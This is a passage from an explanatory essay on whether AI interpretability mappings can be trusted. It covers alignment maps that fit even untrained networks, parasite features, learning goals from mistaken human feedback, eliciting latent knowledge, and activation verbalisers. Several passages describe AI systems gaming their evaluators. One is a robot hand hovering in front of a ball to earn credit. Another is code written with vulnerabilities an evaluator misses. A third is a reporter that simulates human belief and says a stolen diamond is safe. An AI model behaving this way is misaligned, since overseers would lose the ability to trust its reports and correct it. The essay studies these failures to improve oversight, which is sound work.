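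If two networks both reach the optimum, with codes *Q*₁*z* and *Q*₂*z*, then multiplying the first code by *Q*₂*Q*₁⁻¹ gives the second, so the search for a mapping can be limited to linear functions. Training that falls slightly short of the optimum still gives a nearly linear code. The main term in the bound on the error is δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), where δ measures how far training falls short. This is 2δ for ρ = 0.5 but about 50δ for ρ = 0.99, because when frames are almost identical, a nonlinear code can do almost as well in training as a linear one.

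Klindt and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with up to 1,024 latent variables, which they scrambled with a nonlinear function. A linear fit recovered more than 99.9% of the variance in the latents from the network's code, compared with 76% from the scrambled data in the largest case. The network's architecture matched the scrambling function, so the network was capable of undoing the scrambling. Among the latent distributions they tried, recovery was best for the Gaussian.

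They also trained a network on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian process, a linear function of the angles explained 95% of the variance in the code. When the images came from an arm that was carrying out a task, it never explained more than 50%. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to read the model of an agent that learns from its own behaviour, since an agent with a goal doesn't wander at random. (The task data broke several of the assumptions at once, so the test doesn't show how much of the loss came from the shape of the distribution.)

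The paper also proves that an agent planning optimally with a linear code of this kind chooses the same actions, and achieves the same value, as one planning optimally with the true latents. In a test with 30 pairs of starting points and targets, plans made with the Gaussian-trained network were statistically indistinguishable from plans based on the true joint angles.

However, the planning theorem covers only goals that are unaffected by rotating the latents. It covers "Get close to this target" if the network also encodes the target, but not "Keep the first joint at 30 degrees", because the first joint could correspond to any direction in the code. Carrying over a goal like the second requires finding *Q*, which takes at most as many labelled examples as there are latents, provided that the examples are varied enough. An arbitrary mapping would need far more. But whether the stone in the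 vault is a diamond is a yes-or-no variable, not a Gaussian one, so the theorem does not guarantee that the network will recover it.

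## Can a mapping fit everything tested and still be wrong?

A mapping that passes every test may still be wrong, because competing mappings may pass the same tests. Philosophers have made this point about physical theories, languages and computers since the 1920s. In 2025, researchers proved a similar result for neural networks. They also found mappings that pass the usual test on networks that have learned nothing.

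### Rabbits, rings and rocks

W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) imagines a linguist studying an unknown language. A speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, so the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and short stages of a rabbit's life, and pointing can't separate them. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would have to translate "is the same as". If she prefers to translate "gavagai" as "rabbit part", she can translate that phrase as "belongs to the same animal as". Quine concluded that incompatible translations could all fit everything the speakers are disposed to say.

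These rivals do little harm unless someone takes a single word out of one and puts it into a goal. If an agent reads "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" but keeps its own way of counting, an instruction to produce as many gavagai as possible gives it a reason to keep one rabbit alive longer instead of breeding more.

Quine discussed scientific theories in *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World* (1975). If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory, the new theory contradicts the old one but predicts the same observations. Quine thought this case trivial, because swapping the words back reconciles the two. He cautiously believed that our own theory of the world also has rivals that no such redefinition could reconcile. (Natural latents are a partial answer, since they are variables that any rival's latents would have to determine.)

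The mathematician Max Newman had raised a related problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell held that we can know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations between things. Newman objected that this is almost no knowledge at all. Suppose a theory describes five things arranged in a ring. We can take any five pens, number them, and define a relation that holds between pens 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on, back to pen 1. The pens now have the structure the theory describes, wherever they are on the desk. We can do the same with any set that has enough members. Newman considered counting only important relations, but thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic feature of the world.

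De Blanc's algorithm avoids this objection because each model comes with transition matrices, which determine the mapping up to symmetry. Someone examining a neural network has more freedom because she also chooses which patterns of activity count as states.

Hilary Putnam used this freedom in *Representation and Reality* (1988) to argue that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple model of a computer. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B for seven minutes, starting and ending in A. Over the same seven minutes, a rock passes through seven slightly different exact physical states, *r*₁ to *r*₇, one for each minute. If "A" means "*r*₁, *r*₃, *r*₅ or *r*₇" and "B" means "*r*₂, *r*₄ or *r*₆", the rock goes through the same sequence as the automaton, and the laws of physics take it from each state to the next. For automata with inputs and outputs,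 Putnam concluded that any system with the right outward behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers replied that Putnam's mapping covers only the states the rock actually passed through, whereas a computer would also have behaved correctly from other states. He found that requiring correct behavior from those other states was not enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial could still implement any automaton without inputs. He therefore treated a computational state as a list of values and required each value to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, with the parts affecting one another as the computation prescribes. A program with twenty yes-or-no variables has about a million states, and a rock is very unlikely to have twenty parts that interact correctly in all of them.

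Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as a more precise version of this idea. It tests a mapping with interventions. Neural networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons, so researchers apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that recodes a layer's activations as an equally long list of numbers, and look for separate variables in that list. For a network trained on the pair-comparison task, a rotation was enough to reveal the variables. But Putnam's problem returns if the map can be any reversible function.

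### Any algorithm in any network

In their 2025 theorem, Sutter and colleagues consider a network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task. They prove that some alignment map makes the network pass every interchange intervention for that algorithm, under these assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. The network is *input-injective*, so different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
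3. The network is *output-surjective*, so in every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Ordinary networks seem to nearly meet the second and third assumptions. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer (the usual design for language models) with random weights is input-injective with probability 1, if it calculates with unlimited precision. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. Language models with large vocabularies can fail to be output-surjective, but this appears rare in practice.

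The pair-comparison task gives a small example of the map that the proof constructs. The task has four objects, each 0 or 1, so there are 16 inputs, which we number from 1 to 16. Suppose one layer of the network has two neurons. The alignment map recodes the activations for input *i* as the pair (*i*, *i*). The first number stands for the variable *B*₁, which records whether the first two objects match. The second number is spare. To read *B*₁, we look up input *i* and compare its first two objects. This works because no two inputs produce the same activations.

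An interchange intervention replaces the first number with the one from another input. The result is a pair (*i*, *j*) that never occurs when the network runs normally, so we can still choose which activations it stands for. There are 16 × 15 = 240 such pairs. For each one, we work out what the algorithm would answer if it took *B*₁ from input *i* and everything else from input *j*, then assign the pair to unused activations that make the network give that answer. Output-surjectivity guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough for every pair because tiny changes to them don't alter the answer. In this example, 120 pairs go to activations that produce "alike" and the other 120 to ones that produce "different".

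The network now passes every test, but only because we built the answers into the map. By reassigning 128 of the 240 pairs, we could make the unchanged network match the other circuit that Geiger and colleagues describe, in which changing *D*₁ never affects the output. For deeper networks, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare numbers to carry earlier variables forward.

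The construction formally meets Chalmers's requirement because every variable has its own number and we can set each one separately. But the parts exist only in the recoded list, and the map that produces the list can be as contrived as Putnam's definition of "A".

### Maps that work on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps and measured their *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of interchange interventions a map passes, on test cases held out from training.

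Their first task, hierarchical equality, is the pair-comparison task with four numbers for each object instead of one. They trained small networks with three layers of 16 neurons, which solved it almost perfectly. With linear maps, accuracy for the two most natural algorithms dropped substantially in the third layer. This drop matched earlier findings and seemed to show where the network stored its variables. With nonlinear maps, which were reversible neural networks, the drop disappeared. The most complex maps also achieved over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

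The other main task was *indirect object identification*. A short text introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, who find a mango, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", which should be completed with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records who the giver is, so copying its value from a text where the other person gives should switch the answer. Sutter and colleagues tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. On models with random weights, the nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy at every size. They could also fit the algorithm, though less accurately, to the two smallest fully trained models, even though those models never learn the task.

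The theorem doesn't cover random networks, because they don't solve the task, but its proof suggests why the maps still work on them. The network's own answer matters only when nobody intervenes. An intervention that copies a value from a different input creates a list of values that the map can assign to whatever activations give the desired output.

In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm each network used because they had trained it to store that algorithm's intermediate results in its second layer. The task was to decide whether the middle pair of objects matches and at least one of two other pairs does too. One algorithm checks the middle pair, then checks whether either of the others matches. The other first combines the result for the middle pair with the result for each other pair. Linear maps scored almost 100% for the algorithm a network was trained to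 use and only about 65% or 75% for the other. Nonlinear maps scored almost equally well for both, so a researcher relying on them could not have told which algorithm a network used.

Training reduces how complex the map has to be. The largest Pythia model in the study began to learn the mango task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout, even before training started. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close to perfect only at the end.

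Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If they allow only simple maps, they may miss a variable that the network uses but encodes in a complicated way, and if they allow complex maps, they may find the variable even when the network doesn't use it. They have not agreed on how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers who debated *probes*, small models that learn to read a variable from a network's activations, had earlier faced the same problem and never settled it.

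### Would linear maps be safe?

A common policy is to allow only linear maps. This would have given the right answer for the networks with a built-in algorithm. Another reason for the policy, which Geiger and colleagues mention, is that later parts of the system can probably read a linearly encoded variable easily.

But networks don't have to encode variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as an order of magnitude along that direction, and no linear map can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model with a nonlinear encoding. Using only linear maps may therefore miss little at present, but it can't rule out a variable that such maps fail to find.

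Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. One of their examples is the false rule that English uses singular verbs for men ("the man is") and plural verbs for women ("the woman are"). They start with a language model that follows normal grammar and add a neuron that records the subject's gender. The neuron has no connections to later layers, so it cannot affect what the model writes.

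A linear map can exploit it. Suppose the neuron is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Suppose also that the model has a plurality score and gives a plural verb a higher probability than a singular one when the score is positive. The map recodes these two numbers as their sum and their difference (gender minus plurality). We then copy the sum from a sentence about a woman into one about a man.

| | Gender | Plurality | Sum | Difference |
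|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| The woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The man, with the woman's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The plurality score becomes positive, so the model now prefers "are". Someone who saw only this result could conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever both directions exist and the inputs form sufficiently tight, well-separated groups, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Real models already contain directions for many properties irrelevant to the task, so they don't need an extra neuron. In Pythia-1b, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation produced the false gender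 rule on held-out sentences.

Nobody would seriously propose that rule, but their other main example is one researchers have proposed. People carry a one from the units to the tens when adding 27 and 64, but not when adding 18 and 11. If a model has a "carry" variable, copying its value from the second sum to the first should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of such sums correctly, but searches using rotations had not found a carry variable in it. The slightly more flexible map seemed to find one.

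The two dimensions that the map used suggested otherwise. One direction separated sums that needed a carry from sums that didn't, and a perpendicular direction moved the answer up or down by 10. Removing both from the model's activations lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The map could also connect the carry direction to changes in the answer other than 10. For normal subject–verb agreement, which the model does perform, the direction that separated the inputs lined up with the one that changed the verb.

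This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the map had not found how the model carries. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so a small loss of accuracy does not prove that the component was unused. The model might also have a carry variable that it encodes nonlinearly.

### Penalising complexity

Researchers could allow nonlinear maps but penalise complexity, preferring the simplest map that works well enough. This would use the finding that simpler maps suffice for trained networks. But it is hard to decide how large the penalty should be. If a linear map scores 85% and an eight-layer map scores 100%, the extra 15 points could come from a real variable that the network encodes in a complicated way, or from the map computing the answers itself.

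A contrived map may also be simpler than it looks. The 240 assignments in the pair-comparison example don't need a long table, because a few lines of code that run the algorithm can generate them. The rest of the map could still be expensive. It has to recover the input from the activations and find activations that produce a chosen output. But the penalty then depends mainly on how hard the network is to decode and control, which is a different matter from whether it uses the algorithm. (A reporter could use a similar shortcut and work out what a person would believe, a problem known as the human simulator.)

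Parasite features are a harder case for this proposal because they are simple. The false gender rule needs only two directions. Limiting how much a map can stretch activations might exclude some of them, since joining two directions can require amplifying a small difference until it changes the output. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a limit of this kind by defining a network's representations with linear maps that never lengthen a vector. But rotations meet that limit and can still find parasite features. The map in the table is a rotation and a reflection, apart from its overall scale.

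### Does the mapping generalise?

Geiger and colleagues accept even contrived matches but doubt that they explain much. They would judge a mapping by how well it generalises. People usually want to know how a system will behave on inputs they haven't tried, on loosely defined tasks, or after further training. Unlike a contrived mapping, one that relies on how the system actually works should help predict this behaviour.

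The evidence for this comes from a study of language models that decide whether a price lies between two numbers. The task can vary in ways that shouldn't matter, such as giving the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Linear maps that located the relevant variables helped predict how well models would do on variants of a task.

They also report that reversible networks could not learn the interventions that the 2025 theorem describes, but this is true of only one algorithm for hierarchical equality, in which the internal variable is a copy of the first object. Accuracy there stayed near 50%. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it fitted over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million examples it never fitted more than 55%. They concluded that the map was probably too small to represent such a complicated function. The nonlinear maps learned the other algorithms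 well.

Those maps also generalised. Every accuracy in the main experiments, including the 100% on random language models, comes from unseen test data. If "generalises" means "works on new examples from the same source", the criterion fails because a network that has learned nothing can pass it.

A stricter test distinguished the trained model from the random one. In the mango task, the test sentences were new, but their names also appeared in the training sentences, so the map could have learned how a random network happens to encode each name. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps were still perfect and linear maps did reasonably well.

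So the argument from generalisation still holds if the test includes something the map could not have memorised. But this is only one experiment, and a researcher has to decide in advance what counts as new. New names were a natural choice for this task. The vault's owner would want to try new kinds of fake, and she may not think of the one that matters.

Parasite features would probably pass even this test. A model's gender direction is likely to cover "actress" and "uncle" as well as "woman" and "man", so a false rule that depends on it would extend to new words. Further training, which interests Geiger and colleagues, might be more useful here. It could change only one of the two directions, and the apparent variable would then stop working. The parasite experiments did not include further training.

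In a 2009 study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after that study, recommends repeating each interpretability analysis on a network with the same design but random weights, to see whether the trained network does better. For the nonlinear maps in the mango task, the trained network has no advantage on familiar names and a large one on new names. The control would therefore have exposed the flaw in the original result without discarding the better one.

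The paper calls this a low bar, and a parasite feature could probably pass it. A random network is unlikely to have a clean direction for gender and another for plural verbs, so the false rule would look like something the model had learned. When several mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, the paper recommends more targeted interventions. Removing the supposed carry variable was one such intervention.

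The vault's owner should run a similar test. Suppose she finds a variable in the AI's network that correctly indicates whether the diamond is present, and editing it changes what the AI reports. A parasite feature could do both by combining two directions, one that separates pictures with a diamond from pictures without one and another that controls the report. So she should also remove the variable and check whether the AI still guards the diamond as well as before. If it does, either the AI has a backup or its plans never depended on that variable, and she should not yet attach a goal to the variable.

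## Can a goal stated in human concepts be read in an agent's features?

People often teach an AI system a goal by scoring its behaviour, and their scores depend on what they think happened. In one early experiment, an AI had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave it credit when the hand was only in front of the ball. An AI that treats these scores as judgements of what the hand did will learn to hover in front of balls, but one that treats them as judgements of what the evaluators believed happened can learn that they want it to grasp the ball. Leon Lang and Patrick Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* shows when the second approach recovers the goal.

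### A goal as weights on features

A *feature* here is a high-level property that a person cares about, and a *trajectory* is a complete course of events. The person's ontology gives each trajectory ξ a list of numbers λ(ξ), the strength of each feature in it. Her goal is a list of weights *R*, one for each feature, and the value of a trajectory is the weighted sum

*G*(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ)*R*ᵢ.

The person may not know the feature strengths λ(ξ). She sees an observation *o*, such as camera footage, and forms beliefs ε(*o*) about them. Her feedback on *o* is the same sum with the believed strengths, Σ εᵢ(*o*)*R*ᵢ. If we know λ and ε but not her weights *R*ᵢ, how far does her feedback determine *G*?

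In the vault, let the two features be whether the diamond is there and whether the vault is damaged, each 0 or 1. The owner scores two clips:

| Clip | What happened (diamond, damage) | What she believes | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0): a thief left a fake | (1, 0) | 10 |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 7 |

Clip A gives the diamond a weight of 10, and clip B then gives damage a weight of −3. With these weights, a fake diamond in an undamaged vault is worth 0, although she gave footage of that situation a 10. Her mistake doesn't distort the weights because we know what she believed.

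Now suppose she never notices damage, so she believes (1, 0) in both clips and gives both a score of 10. The weight on damage could then be anything. Lang and Forré use *ambiguity* to mean the set of all changes in *G* that we can make by changing the weights without changing any of her feedback. They prove that there is no ambiguity if we can write the features of every possible trajectory as a weighted sum of her beliefs about various observations. If we know nothing about her weights in advance, this condition is also necessary. The beliefs (1, 0) and (1, 1) meet it because we can combine them to make any pair of numbers, but (1, 0) alone does not because every multiple of it has zero for damage.

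In one of their examples, a person judges code by its security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She scores four blocks of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Her scores are compatible with any weight on vulnerabilities, even a positive one, so an AI that learns from them could deliberately write insecure code. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that she does notice removes the ambiguity, even if she still misreads the other block. We can therefore learn from an unreliable evaluator, as long as she sometimes notices each kind of problem and we know what she believed each time.

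Knowing something about the goal can also make up for missing observations. In another example, a hand on a 2 × 2 grid should press a button, and the evaluator sees the grid only from below. She can't distinguish some positions from their mirror images, so her feedback would be consistent with a reward of 1 in one position and −1 in its mirror image. The ambiguity disappears if we know that she values a position and its mirror image equally.

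### Replacing the person's features with the AI's

Nobody has a complete list of a person's features or exact formulas for λ and ε. Lang and Forré therefore ask when another model with its own features can replace the person's model. One model *covers* another if it can express every combination of goal and feedback that the other can.

Suppose an AI has features λ̂(ξ) for trajectories and ε̂(*o*) for observations. Their Theorem 3.5 implies that the AI's model covers the person's if one linear function Ψ satisfies

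Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) and Ψε̂(*o*) = ε(*o*)

for every trajectory and observation. The same function has to translate the AI's features for what happened into the person's true features, and its features for an observation into her beliefs. The proof is short. We can turn weights *R* on her features into weights Ψᵀ*R* on the AI's features, and the weighted sums stay the same.

For example, suppose the AI stores only the sum and the difference of the vault's two features. Adding the difference to the sum and halving the result gives the diamond feature, and subtracting it and halving gives the damage feature, so a linear Ψ exists. The owner's belief about clip A has a sum of 1 and a difference of 1, and her belief about clip B has a sum of 2 and a difference of 0. Scores of 10 for A and 7 for B require weights of 3.5 on the sum and 6.5 on the difference. These weights give 0 for an undamaged vault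 with a fake diamond and −3 for a damaged vault without a diamond, as the owner's own weights do. We can find them without knowing Ψ, as long as it exists.

The condition on beliefs is essential. If the AI recognises the fake in clip A and uses its own features, (0, 0), no weights can produce a score of 10. An AI with an extra feature for convincing fakes could fit the score by assigning them a value of 10.

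Lang and Forré propose taking both sets of features from a *foundation model*, a large network trained on broad data. One copy receives the full record of events, and its activations serve as λ̂. An adapted copy receives only what the person saw, and its activations serve as ε̂. Developers would train a linear probe to predict the person's feedback from the adapted copy's activations, then apply the same probe to the full record. *Sparse autoencoders*, networks that represent activations using a large set of features with only a few active at once, give some reason to hope that a linear Ψ exists. People can interpret many of these features, and the map from activations to features is roughly linear.

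Getting ε̂ to match the person's beliefs is the most speculative step, as they acknowledge, and they report no experiments. If the person only lacks information, showing the unmodified network the same footage she sees may be enough. If she also lacks the ability to interpret the footage, developers could prompt the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a less capable version from earlier in its training. But a prompt might change what the network writes without changing its internal features.

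Even if Ψ exists, the owner's scores may not determine the weights on the AI's features. Suppose the AI has one feature for "looks like a diamond" and another for "is a diamond". An owner who never suspects a fake believes in both or neither, so her score of 10 fixes only the sum of the two weights. A training method that penalizes large weights would set both to 5, which makes a fake worth 5. The theory rules this out by requiring that both the AI's model and the owner's have no ambiguity. An AI that draws many distinctions would need feedback on many kinds of observation to meet this requirement.

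### Two reporters with the same answers

Developers could train a reporter to tell the owner whether the diamond is in the vault, instead of inferring her goal from her scores. Christiano and colleagues analyse this approach. The vault's AI predicts what the camera will show after a sequence of actions. People label the cases they understand, and the reporter learns to give the same answers from the AI's internal state.

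Two different reporters would do equally well in training. The *direct translator* converts the AI's variables into the person's. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the predicted video. In Lang and Forré's terms, the translator computes λ and the simulator computes ε, which agree whenever people understand what they see. If the labels contain mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces the mistakes. Later, the AI might find a way to swap the diamond without any person being able to detect it. The translator would then report the theft, while the simulator would report that the diamond was safe.

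*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a reporter that reveals what the AI's model represents. It covers only straightforward questions whose answers the model contains. In the sealed box, for instance, no reading depends on which stone is inside, so a predictor need not represent the difference.

Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" tries to describe a plausible situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. One counterexample is enough to reject the proposal.

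Some proposals try to collect correct labels for cases that an ordinary observer would mislabel. For example, a person could tamper with the vault herself and then label the result. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. She exploits one, while an observer checks three others and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer would give wrong answers in training. A reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all hundred, would answer correctly in training but still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

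AI assistants might teach the labellers that physics. But training assistants that can explain a network's knowledge could cost far more than training the network itself, so the explanations might always lag behind what the network knows. The labellers could also adopt whatever model predicts best, but as we saw, this model might have no variable for "diamond".

Other proposals add a penalty that should make training less likely to produce the simulator. The last row of the table comes from ARC's *ELK prize results*, and the other rows come from the original report.

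| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the translator | How a bad reporter could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator needs an entire model of human reasoning | The AI's model may be so large that translating one concept is even more complex |
| Long computation | A translator can reuse the AI's own reasoning | Simulating a person may be easy for every training question |
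| Reliance on the AI's late results | A simulator has to wait for the finished video | If a robber disables the camera first, what the owner will believe is clear before the theft is |
| Working with many different AIs | A translator depends on the details of one AI's model | A simulator can recognise the expected AI and give nonsense answers for any other |
| Inconsistent answers in similar cases | A simulator reports tampering only when people could see it | A simulator can also make its stories consistent |
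| Answers that don't depend on the AI's internal state | A simulator needs only the video and the actions | A simulator can use that state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video |

The counterexample to penalising computation is less decisive than most. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of training questions that would make translation reliably need less computation than the alternative. When ARC ran a prize contest for new ideas, its *Prizes for ELK proposals* still described the problem as unsolved in the worst case. According to Longterm Wiki, the contest attracted 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 or $100,000 prizes for a solution.

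A method with a counterexample might still work on real networks. Mallen and colleagues tested this with "quirky" language models, trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could often read the correct answer from a model's activations even when the model gave the wrong one. Longterm Wiki reports that the probes recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. A separate method for flagging unusual behaviour scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew the right answers and had created the errors themselves. A model that learned to deceive people during ordinary training might not represent the truth in a form that a linear probe can read.

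### Would a solution prove too much?

One argument for doubting that a general solution exists starts by assuming one. Given correct labels for a set of easy cases, the method produces a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", but does answer "yes" in at least one case outside the set. That answer must be right, so developers can add the case to the labelled set and run the method again. If they can always find a new predictor that computes something useful, they can repeat this until the labelled set covers every case.

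The result seems too good to be true, because extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people value. If a surgical robot turned a pet dog into its own mirror image, every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its mirrored body could not use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. A reporter that handled both cases correctly would seem to have learned what people want from dogs and diamonds from labels that contained only answers to simple factual questions.

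A natural reply is that the reporter can leave unclear cases unanswered, because the owner needs only one plan that clearly keeps the diamond safe. Defenders of the argument respond that knowing which cases to leave unanswered also requires knowledge of human values, since geometry alone doesn't explain why rotating a dog is harmless but mirroring it is not.

The argument does not prove impossibility. Nobody has shown that the repeated process would reach every case, and the assumption that a useful predictor can always be found is very strong. If a question has no settled answer in some case, the predictor has nothing to compute. The argument still gives developers a good reason to ask which cases a guarantee covers.

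### Translating activations into language

A reporter that answers in ordinary language needs a standard for correct translation. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) compares two standards in a study of pairs of artificial agents that had learned to cooperate by exchanging lists of numbers. One standard requires a message and its translation to give a listener the same *beliefs*, and the other requires them to lead the listener to the same *actions*.

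Giving a listener accurate beliefs can conflict with helping her act correctly. Suppose a speaker sees one of three shapes, and a listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. The speaker's language has a word for each shape, but the listener's has only "many" (sides) and "few". The target is a large hexagon. The other many-sided shape is small, and the shape with few sides is large. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener the more accurate belief, but she may pull the wrong lever because one of the many-sided shapes is small. Translating it as "few" gives her a false belief about the shape but leads her to pull the right lever, since the only shape with few sides is large.

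Andreas and colleagues compared messages and phrases by the beliefs they produce because they wanted people to understand the agents, not just cooperate with them. Their method picks the phrase that minimises the average KL divergence between the beliefs produced by the message and by the phrase. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and this divergence is at most *D* nats, a rational listener loses at most √(2*D*) in expected reward. This bound is useful only for close translations. For "hexagon" and "many", *D* is about 0.69 and the bound is 1.18, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 1.

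"Translating Neuralese" tested its translation method on a game in which two drivers who cannot see each other have to avoid a collision, using nearly 400 games played by people. A simulated human listener read a translated message from an artificial agent and guessed which of two situations the agent was in. The listener was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 45% for a method that chose the phrase people most often used in similar situations. When human messages were translated for an agent, the agent guessed correctly 61% of the time. Agents reading each other's messages without translation were right 85% of the time. The method did better in simpler games about colours and birds.

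More recent systems use one language model, a *verbaliser*, to describe the activations of another, the *target*. A verbaliser is a much more flexible mapping than a linear probe, and it has knowledge of its own. It could therefore recover the target's input from the activations and answer as if it had read the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether this happens.

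They examined two methods. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into the verbaliser, which gets no further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about the activations for a whole text. As a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, with no activations. The first test used real facts, such as a country's currency. The other tests used invented people whose biographies they had taught only to the target model. The table gives accuracy for Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

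| Test | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real facts, average of six categories | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Invented people whose country fits their name | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| The same people with countries shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Invented names and invented countries | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On real facts, the activations gave no advantage over the text. LIT scored 0.72 in the second test, but its score fell to 0.03 when the countries no longer fitted the names, so the verbaliser had mostly been guessing from the names rather than drawing on the target's knowledge.

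Li and colleagues also trained a separate network to reconstruct the input from the target's activations. An ordinary model that saw only the reconstruction scored 0.82 on currencies, compared with 0.79 for LIT. On athletes' sports it scored 0.76, compared with 0.84 for LIT. In another test, they taught the invented facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero, but LIT gave the "correct" answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these may have been guesses, since each question had few possible answers.

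These results show that a verbaliser can behave much like the human simulator, working out a plausible answer from the input. They do not show that activations contain no information beyond the input, because the verbalisers read only early and middle layers. The target could answer questions about the invented people, but the answers may not yet have been present in those layers.

Developers have since trained verbalisers on a larger scale. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) used about a million examples and four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. An oracle trained on a model's activations can examine fine-tuned versions of that model without more training, which helps auditors find out what fine-tuning has changed. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours of GPU time.

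*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says that reconstructed text still makes oracles hard to evaluate, and proposes better training conversations and using activations from several layers at once. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. Its experiments keep the training procedure fixed and change only which model supplies the activations, so the choice of model can affect what an oracle learns to ignore.

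Anthropic (2026) introduced *natural language autoencoders*, which need no labelled answers. A verbaliser turns an activation into text, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Both models are trained to recover the original activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that the descriptions become more informative during training.

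A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that the words have their usual meaning. If the verbaliser and the reconstructor both swapped "dog" and "cake" throughout, the score would be the same and a human reader would be misled. The same symmetry made de Blanc's algorithm fail in the vault. The verbaliser might also score well by passing on the input text, from which the reconstructor could infer the activation.

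In practice, the verbaliser starts from a language model's plausible guesses, which should favour ordinary meanings. A follow-up, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, compares this with starting from deliberately bad guesses, such as describing a baking recipe as a text about dogs. It doesn't call the bad guesses false, because nobody knows for certain what the underlying computation represents.

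Checking a description against something outside the network gives better evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions helped researchers find the training data that caused this. The researchers could inspect that data, so they didn't have to rely on the descriptions alone.

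### When the person lacks a concept

Even a perfect translator can only use concepts that the person has. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect that an important concept is missing. For example, a traveller who believes the world is flat might navigate by her distances to the North and South Poles. She expects that moving closer to one pole takes her further from the other, but if she dives deep into the ocean, she can get closer to both. Her two concepts will then seem to contradict each other until she learns about depth on a round Earth.

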